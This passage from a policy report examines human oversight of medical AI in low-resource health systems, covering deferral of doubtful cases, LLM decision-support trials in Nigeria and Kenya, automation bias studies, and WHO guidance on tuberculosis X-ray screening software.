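This makes sign-off more attractive, but in the district, sign-off would match AI alone only if the house officers could find 89% of cases unaided. If they could do that, the district would have little need for the software.

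The district could also queue the unread images, but the queue would grow by 34,000 images a year and after one year would hold more than five years' work. A backlog can build up even with a much smaller shortage than the district's, which is 85% of the hours it needs. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report in the United Kingdom, which is short of about 30% of the radiologists it needs. Delay also reduces R, because a tuberculosis result that arrives six months late does less for the patient, who may have infected others in the meantime.

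The radiologist in the example would find 57 cases by reading images in the order they arrive. Reading the flagged images first would raise that to 342, the same number as reading only flagged images, but the other 34,000 patients would be waiting for a result instead of having an all-clear. A strict sign-off rule might not permit even this, since the software's output would already affect how long patients wait.

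A less trained reader could raise s to 1. Whether that person's review improves on the software alone depends on how the clinic combines the two readings. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared X-ray readings by AI and one emergency physician with CT scans of the same patients. Counting an X-ray as abnormal when either of them flagged it gave 90% sensitivity, but reduced specificity to 90% from the AI's 97%. Requiring both to agree raised specificity to 99.5% but cut sensitivity to 45%. A clinic that acts on the AI's positive results only after a clinician confirms them uses the second rule, and would miss more than half of the abnormalities. These figures were calculated from separate readings, so the physician could not reconsider after seeing the AI's result.

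The less trained reader's time also has other uses. The 2,000 hours that a clinical officer spent on X-rays could have gone to 8,000 consultations of 15 minutes each.

### Escalating only the doubtful cases

Escalation means that the AI, or a rule around it, passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. Sending every flagged image to the radiologist is a crude version because it includes images on which the software is almost certainly right and omits doubtful ones just below the cut-off. A more selective system escalates the cases in which a human is likely to do better than the software. The simplest way to do this is to choose two scores by hand. The AI decides cases below the lower score and above the higher one, and a human decides those in between.

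A system can also learn where to draw these lines. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a program developed mainly at Google that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test, but not the image.

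From these records, CoDoC estimates how the AI and the clinicians compare at each score. A clinician may catch a missed case or raise a false alarm when the AI would clear the patient, and may correct a false alarm or dismiss a real case when the AI would flag the patient. CoDoC defers to the clinician at scores where the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The health service sets how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity in this comparison. Because real cases are few, CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a handful of patients doesn't determine the result. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) illustrates the expected pattern, in which the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores and a clinician decides those in between.

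The team tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally examine each mammogram. With CoDoC deferring only some cases to that double reading, human readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7. The programme would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48 and found as many cancers.

A version that needed less specialist time deferred to one reader and used only 15% of that reader's normal workload, the same share that the imaginary district can cover. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its accuracy as superior to double reading, which is generous because its specificity was slightly higher (96.5% against 96.1%) but its sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%). In the study, differences of less than five percentage points counted as acceptable.

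The tuberculosis results are more relevant to the district, and less encouraging. Dvijotham and colleagues used X-rays from nearly 24,000 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with readings from radiologists and five commercial AI products. For three products, deferral improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but a radiologist had to read one image in every 2.9 to 3.8. In the district that would take 530 to 690 hours, and each hour would avoid one to four confirmatory tests, compared with 17 in the example. One reason is that the Dhaka radiologists correctly cleared only 62% of people without tuberculosis, while the example assumed 90%. Unless the confirmatory test is very expensive, a programme would do better to run the extra tests than to pay radiologists to read the deferred images.

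For the two strongest products, deferring doubtful cases to radiologists didn't help. The researchers let the system train on the test data to find the upper limit for any method based on confidence scores, and the gain was still close to zero. A rule requiring radiologists to review those cases would have used their time without improving accuracy.

All of this work used historical records, and no patient's care depended on it. The clinicians had also read the images without knowing that they were difficult for a machine. Knowing this might change how they read.

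### Later work on escalation

The best live evidence comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, reading workload fell by 44.3% and screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with ordinary double reading. A human still read every mammogram, so the trial supports removing a second reader, which the district never had, but doesn't show that removing the only reader is safe.

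Whether it is acceptable to leave images unread depends heavily on how many are skipped. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 past mammograms, counting only cancers that radiologists had caught. Leaving the 36% with the lowest AI scores unread would have missed 30 of these cancers, or one for every 1,370 unread images. Extending this to 75% would have missed another 111, or one for every 400 additional images. The first hours of specialist time saved therefore lead to far fewer missed cancers per hour than later ones.

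Ordinary deferral assigns each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. For chest X-rays, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion. On 324 images with real radiologists' readings, this system reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38% of cases. Radiologists who always saw the AI's opinion reached 92.3%. Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone on these images, but it did improve accuracy on two larger sets, where the AI opinions were simulated.

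The gain on the 324 images needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The best version did as well when given only the abnormality in question as it did when also given the AI's output. It had apparently learned who is better at each abnormality rather than which patients' cases are doubtful. Deferring 38% of the district's images would take about 760 hours of specialist time.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect uneven results. It considers rules that combine a human's and an AI's confidence without knowing how their errors are related. Any such rule that is guaranteed never to be less accurate than the weaker of the two must in effect always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain. To do better, a system has to learn from records of how the two perform on the same cases.

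Those records take a modest amount of specialist time. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred examples are typically enough, and the district's radiologist would need 25 hours to read 500. But at 1% prevalence, only about five of 500 ordinary patients would have the disease, so the district would have to add known cases from elsewhere.

### Confident errors

Selective escalation can't catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. In the district, the AI clears 40 people who have the disease. A good deferral system would send those with scores near the cut-off to the radiologist. The rest have scores well below it, so nobody will read their X-rays. The problem is worse if the software does badly on a whole group of patients. Marey and colleagues cite a model whose sensitivity was up to 33% lower in younger patients, probably because its training data included too few of them.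 The clinic couldn't tell from a low score that it was wrong for this reason.

The overall error rate can meet a target despite these misses. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, describes a method that releases as many AI answers as possible while keeping their error rate below a chosen limit. The district's 40 missed cases are 0.12% of its 34,000 all-clears, which would satisfy most limits, but they are one in ten of the people who are ill. A health ministry would instead need to limit the share of ill people who are missed.

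Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but uses up the hours that escalation was supposed to save. Nash and colleagues report that software set to a sensitivity above 99% had a specificity of only 28% to 67%. In the district, it would miss no more than four people, but the radiologist would need about 670 to 1,450 hours to read everything it flagged.

The district also would not know how many people it was missing. Hospitals normally detect reporting errors by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, which they can't do when only software has read the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. Rereading 1,000 of the district's cleared images would take 50 hours, a sixth of its annual supply of specialist time, and would find about one missed case on average.

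## Whether the available reviewers catch errors

In the places that most need medical AI, the person overseeing it is usually a mid-level health worker rather than a specialist. Studies in Nigeria and Kenya suggest that these workers reject some of the AI's bad advice but accept a good deal of it, and also ignore much of its good advice. The studies concern large language models (LLMs), which generate text, rather than the image-reading software discussed so far. An LLM can comment on a whole consultation, from the questions the worker asked to the drugs they prescribed, so its overseer has many more kinds of error to catch than someone checking a tuberculosis score.

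### Community health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test, which took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Each of 660 patients first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker then revised it. Neither version affected the patient's care. A doctor examined the same patient separately, treated them, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Because of a software error, doctors in the first few weeks always saw the original plan first, so the ratings cover only the 491 patients who came later. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

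The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, but the doctors saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but tests that the doctors considered useless rose by about a quarter. The revised plans included 27 extra anaemia tests and 15 extra tests for urinary tract infection, and only two of these 42 tests found disease. In one case the AI advised a worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

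The AI recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The workers adopted about a third of the changes. The table below, calculated from the study's counts, shows how well they chose. Its last two columns give the number of changes towards the doctor's plan minus the number away from it.

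| Type of recommendation | Share adopted if it moved the plan towards the doctor's | Share adopted if it moved the plan away | Net changes per 100 patients if workers had adopted everything | Net changes per 100 patients in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | +6 | +10 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | −12 | −4 |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% | +21 | +10 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | +51 | +13 |
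| All | 37% | 34% | +66 | +30 |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the human in the loop doesn't filter out the less helpful advice. That is fair for the total, but the results differ by task. If the workers had adopted every recommendation about drugs and tests, their plans would have moved slightly further from the doctors'. By adopting only some, they moved slightly closer, so their review did some good for the decisions that can hurt a patient most directly. But they lost far more by ignoring useful suggestions about what to ask, examine and explain.

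These differences are small, and the count gives trivial and vital changes equal weight. Another LLM classified the recommendations. The doctors' plans were an imperfect standard, because the doctors also failed to order tests for most patients with anaemia.

The workers rarely noticed errors at the time. They reported errors in 0.5% of consultations, although reporting one meant extra paperwork. They said the AI had helped them provide better care 95% of the time. Outside the study, they said, they would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. The test was therefore harder than their normal job, but it resembles the work they would do in a clinic with no doctor to refer to.

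### Harmful advice in Kenyan notes

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi that employs mainly clinical officers, built an LLM tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. In the first version, clinicians treating patients clicked a button to ask for its comments. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of the 115, fully in 25 and partly in 42, so clinicians kept it out of the notes in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the advice.

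The tool also removed or reduced a risk in 118 consultations where the clinician's first draft was unsafe, so it probably did more good than harm. But Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful outputs and only 22% of the beneficial ones.

That inference is doubtful, because "harmful" included cases where the AI failed to object to a mistake. The researchers audited the 37 cases the panel had rated major and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's draft. A clinician who ignored the AI and left such a draft alone would still have the harmful advice in the final notes. But good advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed something, and in 62% of consultations they changed nothing in response to the AI. Inertia could therefore explain much of the gap.

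The study doesn't report how many of the 67 errors were already in the draft, so the AI introduced at most 67, and probably fewer. An endorsed error is still a failure of oversight, since neither the clinician nor the AI corrected the other.

### How AI Consult interrupts clinicians

Penda found that clinicians often didn't ask for advice, so in January 2025 it introduced a version that runs by itself. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the LLM checks the record so far and returns one of three signals:

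- a green tick if it finds no problem;
- a yellow bell if it has a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore;
- a red pop-up if it finds a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and carry on without changing anything. This assistive AI reverses the usual oversight arrangement because it reviews the clinician's work, and the clinician can overrule it.

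Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Red alerts at first appeared whenever the clinician left out parts of the patient's history. Penda had to relax the rules for these alerts because clinicians who see too many start to ignore them.

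Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians had the tool. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which meant one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the LLM, funded the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

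At first the alerts had almost no effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it.

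Even when a visit ended with a green signal for treatment, the doctors found treatment errors 34% of the time, compared with 68% when it ended with a red one. For laboratory tests and other investigations, the signal's colour was unrelated to the error rate.

Responding to alerts also takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If the mean difference were the same, the tool would add about 23,000 clinician hours across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. A later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the added time may be much smaller once the tool is established.

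### A trial with patients' health as the main outcome

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. A failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

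The two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients treated with the tool and 401 of the others. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimate changed direction, to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore didn't establish a benefit to patients. It was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

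The notes did improve. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts, which is the closest any of these studies comes to observing oversight in real care. It considered 918 of the alerts safe and appropriate, 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if clinicians responded badly to all 82 alerts that were not rated safe and appropriate, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice. Clinicians therefore neglected good warnings far more often than they followed bad ones. A rule that lets clinicians reject AI advice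 protects patients from the few bad alerts, but it also lets clinicians dismiss the many good ones.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in each group of the Kenyan trial, which left little room for improvement. Recovery also depends on things the clinician can't control, such as whether the patient takes the medicine. Two weeks is too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, and in any case the tool didn't lead to more new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so a weaker service might gain more from the tool if it could support the computers and coaching the tool needs.

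Alternatively, the clinicians may have improved their writing more than their care. AI Consult checks the notes, so a clinician can pass by writing more. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it.

The Nigerian study suggests that academic doctors and treating doctors can judge the same plans very differently. Academic doctors read the notes of 59 patients, chosen because the treating doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or saw a large difference between the original and revised plans. The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the revised plans did better by 16 percentage points. The treating doctors saw no clear improvement in the same patients' plans. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the academic doctors thought more worth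 treating. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right, but they had never met the patients.

Patients' own reports may miss errors, because someone who goes home with an unnecessary antibiotic may be satisfied. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

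The Nigerian and Kenyan studies all measure what AI adds to a clinician's work. None of them included patients whose care followed the AI's plan without review, so they don't measure what a clinician's review adds to that plan. Whether to require review depends on this, and nobody has measured it in a clinic for this kind of work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, occurs only when the person has contrary evidence within reach. A health worker who accepts the wrong drug because they never learned the right one isn't showing automation bias, since they had no reason to doubt the AI. A doctor shows it if they would have diagnosed the case correctly alone but change their answer to match the AI's. A warning or more time might help the doctor but won't help the health worker, who needs training or someone to ask. The Nigerian and Kenyan studies can't distinguish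 automation bias from lack of knowledge.

Researchers measure this bias by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Expertise helped a great deal, but even the experts got more than half of these images wrong, so requiring a specialist would not remove the problem.

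*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice.

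Although using the AI was optional, doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough. Half the cases contained an error, whereas the Kenyan panel found harmful advice in about one consultation in 13. A clinician who has seen a dozen acceptable answers in a row may be less alert to the next one than a doctor taking part in an experiment.

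### When the reviewer knows less than the AI

Even an unbiased reviewer can make decisions worse by overruling a system that is usually right. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, a health worker alone would get 700 right, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree in 340 cases, and the AI would be right in 270 of those. If the worker always overruled the AI, correct decisions would fall from 900 to 700. But if the worker overruled it in only 70 cases and was right in 50, the total would rise to 930. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve decisions if they can tell when they are more likely to be right.

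In evaluations, LLMs can already outperform clinicians. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) scored 524 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, and the LLMs did better than local clinicians.

Putting a clinician in charge of a system that outperforms them can waste much of its advantage. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, 24 of them still in training, diagnosed written cases. Those with access to an LLM scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. That model is long out of date, but ignoring a stronger one would sacrifice even more accuracy.

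The AI has an advantage in written and simulated cases because someone has already put the relevant facts into words. In a clinic, the worker has to ask the right questions, examine the patient and notice what the patient doesn't mention. A written case also can't show whether the patient can pay for a test, whether the pharmacy stocks the drug, or whether the patient will return. High scores on such cases are a good reason to doubt that the reviewer always knows better, but they don't prove that the AI would do better in a clinic.

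### Four conditions for useful review

To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognise it, time to look for it, authority to reject the output, and a practical way to intervene. A reviewer who lacks any of these can still approve outputs, but the review won't make them safer. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets largely the same requirements.

Workers in Kano most clearly lacked knowledge, as they adopted unhelpful recommendations about tests almost as often as helpful ones. At Penda, the problem was time. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so an alert came too late to be much use, however well they understood it. Doctors who review remotely face the same difficulty if they can't reach the patient again.

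Penda's clinicians were formally free to reject the AI's advice, but the network also ranked them by how often they left a red alert unresolved. That measure counts a justified rejection as a failure. Since over 90% of the alerts in the later trial were sound, the ranking probably did more good than harm, but it also gave clinicians a reason to comply when an alert was wrong. A fairer measure would exclude rejections that a second clinician considered justified.

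The ability to intervene depends on resources as well as timing. To act on a justified doubt about a diagnosis, a clinical officer needs a test, another drug or a hospital to refer the patient to. Without these, the officer may be blamed for an error they could not prevent, which is one reason for proposals to make institutions liable instead.

### What local workers know

The best reply to these doubts is that reviewers don't need to know more medicine than the AI if they know more about the patient and the place. A clinical officer can confidently reject some of the advice described in the Kenyan safety review, for example. AI Consult treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which lies at about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In the 2025 survey,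 one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

But the AI has only what the health worker writes down. Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect of giving the LLM a doctor's observations of each patient instead. Per 100 patients, it made about 10 more helpful recommendations about tests and 7 fewer unhelpful ones. Its advice on prescriptions barely changed, and it still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient.

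Local workers may contribute more by gathering information than by checking conclusions. In the 2025 study, AI Consult's largest effect was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. A mandate that counts only approvals and rejections would not record that contribution.

### Designs that help reviewers catch errors

Penda's experience suggests that coaching matters as much as software. In the first month, before the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made only 4% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, a difference that could be due to chance. After the coaching began, the reduction was 13%. Penda was also improving the software during that first month, so the larger reduction can't be attributed to coaching alone.

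Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues meant to reduce automation bias. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice. The traffic light was based on ratings from three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the cues helped.

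The format of an AI's explanation also affects whether reviewers catch its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats with radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of that work, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Doctors are used to such lists, but they may be the riskier format.

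Less experienced reviewers have the most to gain from good advice but may also be the most easily misled by bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. All three experiments tested doctors, so a health ministry would need to test the designs on clinical officers before relying on them.

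Using several models is unlikely to be too expensive, since the LLM in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient. Speed could be a bigger obstacle, because Penda chose its model partly for its quick replies. If the models that produce the traffic light make the same mistake as the original model, the light will be green, and the reviewer will have one more reason to accept the error.

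## Screening without a human reader: tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease

Software already screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a human reader, and its result decides who gets a laboratory test or an appointment with a specialist. The software gives a yes-or-no result for one disease, and a later test or examination can show whether the people it flags have that disease. The health workers in Kano and Nairobi, by contrast, had to judge advice about a whole consultation, and even doctors disagreed about whether that advice was right.

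### From score to laboratory test

A radiographer or technician takes a digital frontal chest X-ray, and the software gives the image an abnormality score. CAD4TB scores from 0 to 100, and Qure.ai's qXR scores from 0 to 1. The score rises with the likelihood of tuberculosis, but it isn't a probability. The programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores at or above it gives sputum for GeneXpert or a similar test. Anyone who scores lower goes home or, if they came because they felt ill, needs a clinician to look for another cause.

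In Uganda, laboratory tests were far more likely to find tuberculosis in people with high qXR scores than in people with low ones. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 52,835 people screened with qXR in tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs around Kampala. The laboratory found one case for about every 4 tests among people who scored 0.9 or more, one for every 40 among those who scored between 0.4 and 0.59, and one for every 127 among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

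### What the WHO recommended

In 2021 the WHO said that programmes may use such software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it recommends tuberculosis screening. The recommendation covers both screening, which seeks out people who haven't asked for care, and triage, which sorts patients who have come to a clinic. WHO's *Screening* classes it as conditional, with low-certainty evidence. A conditional recommendation leaves each country free to decide whether to adopt it.

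The evidence came from independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit Insight CXR. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the expert panel didn't know which brand was which. The evaluators set each product to 90% sensitivity and compared its specificity with that of human readers. The panel couldn't combine the results into one estimate because of methodological problems, but the ranges for software and human readers overlapped enough that the panel saw little difference between them.

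This comparison favours the software in one respect, because the evaluators could find the 90% setting only by knowing who had tuberculosis, whereas a programme has to choose its threshold in advance. But the study's human readers were probably better than those in most clinics. The panel noted that general practitioners and others without radiology training often read X-rays, so the software may compare better with them.

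The recommendation also covers only frontal digital X-rays and lung tuberculosis that a laboratory can confirm. The panel had no evidence on whether the software could tell tuberculosis from other chest diseases, and it counted the failure to detect those diseases as a drawback of removing the human reader.

By 2024 manufacturers had released new versions of the three products, and many competitors had appeared. The WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for testing by FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostics. The WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), reports separate results for community and clinic screening. Six products met the standard, according to the announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The WHO still didn't recommend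 the software for children under 15, and it repeated that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. It also left the original recommendation unchanged in its guidelines on tuberculosis and other illnesses (WHO, 2025).

Programmes can still keep a human reader for some images. *Computer-aided detection for chest radiographs in active case finding* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to combine readers with software, including one in which a human reads every X-ray that the software marks as abnormal. But the WHO doesn't require a human reader, so it has in effect replaced prior sign-off with institutional control. The WHO approves the product, and the national programme sets the threshold and provides the laboratory test.

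### How a programme sets its threshold

A lower threshold finds more people with tuberculosis but uses more laboratory tests. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, modelled this choice for 10,000 people in South African communities, 100 of whom have the disease. The modelled costs include treatment, even for people wrongly diagnosed.

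| Who gets the laboratory test | Laboratory tests | Cases found, out of 100 | People wrongly diagnosed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $305,338 |
| CAD4TB score of 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $220,036 |
| CAD4TB score of 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $145,636 |
| CAD4TB score of 50 or more, the manufacturer's setting | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $89,086 |

The manufacturer's setting has the lowest average cost, at about $2,200 for each person found and treated, but it misses 60 of the 100. Averages are a poor guide because each further reduction in the threshold finds fewer additional people and costs more. Lowering it from 50 to 24 finds 10 more people at about $5,700 each. Going from 24 to 5 finds another 9 at about $8,300 each, and testing everyone finds the last 6 at about $14,200 each. A ministry has to decide when the money would do more good elsewhere,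 a decision in which radiologists have no special expertise.

Laboratory capacity also affects the choice of threshold. The Ugandan team began with qXR's recommended threshold of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly because it had tests to spare for research. A programme short of test cartridges would have to raise the threshold instead.

Sung and colleagues also tried different thresholds for different groups. Men in Uganda were more likely to have tuberculosis than women, and older people more often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons. They therefore looked for the score in each group at which 2% of tests would be positive, or one case per 50 tests. That score was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. With the same specificity, sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9%, a small gain that takes almost no extra laboratory work.

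A threshold that works in one country may fail in another. With the same version of CAD4TB, reaching 90% sensitivity took a threshold of 5 in South Africa and 9 in Lesotho, both far below the manufacturer's 50. A programme therefore needs local data to set its threshold. Using a WHO calibration toolkit, Scott and colleagues calculated that measuring accuracy to within five percentage points takes at least 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without. If 1% of a community has the disease, finding 138 cases means testing about 13,800 people, so a national programme should do this work rather than a district. Recruiting hospital patients instead would overstate the software's accuracy, because they tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

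The programme also has to recheck its threshold when the software or the images change. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* that companies regularly release versions with claimed improvements, but that nobody had independently compared Lunit's. *Bridging the analog divide* tested the program Genki on 1,466 X-rays from Viet Nam, both as digital files and as photographs of printed films. Genki separated sick from healthy people about equally well in both formats, but it gave the photographs higher scores. A clinic that used the same threshold for both formats would therefore send more people for tests when it used printed films.

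### Accuracy against human readers

CAD4TB did slightly better than expert readers on the South African X-rays. When the experts flagged any abnormality, they had 85.6% sensitivity and 49.8% specificity, compared with 85.4% and 54.1% for CAD4TB at a threshold of 10. When they flagged only signs of active tuberculosis, they had 70.7% sensitivity and 63.5% specificity, compared with 76.2% and 70.6% for CAD4TB at a threshold of 24.

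A larger retrospective Chinese study, *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening*, also favours the software. It covered 49,919 older people, of whom 101 appeared in the tuberculosis register over three years. The software had identified 38 more of those 101 than radiologists had. Some may have fallen ill only after the X-ray, so the radiologists did not necessarily overlook 38 visible cases.

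Software that matches the experts can still be inaccurate. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB had 45% specificity in South Africa, well short of the WHO's 70% target. In Uganda, qXR had an estimated 90% sensitivity and 84% specificity at a threshold of 0.1. The choice of software explains at most part of this difference. In the South African sample, 29% of people had had tuberculosis before and 25% had HIV, while in Uganda 1.4% had had tuberculosis before and 6.6% were known to have HIV. Scott and colleagues also drew their comparison group largely from people with symptoms, risk factors or abnormal X-rays, in whom tuberculosis is harder to rule out than in the general public.

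The software also works less well for some patients who most need a diagnosis. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. In South Africa this figure was 76% for people with HIV and 85% for those without. It was also 76% for people over 55, and it was lower in people who had had tuberculosis before or had no symptoms. Older people and people with HIV are more likely to die of tuberculosis, so a programme with enough laboratory tests could test them directly, without using the software.

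### What the laboratory test can't correct

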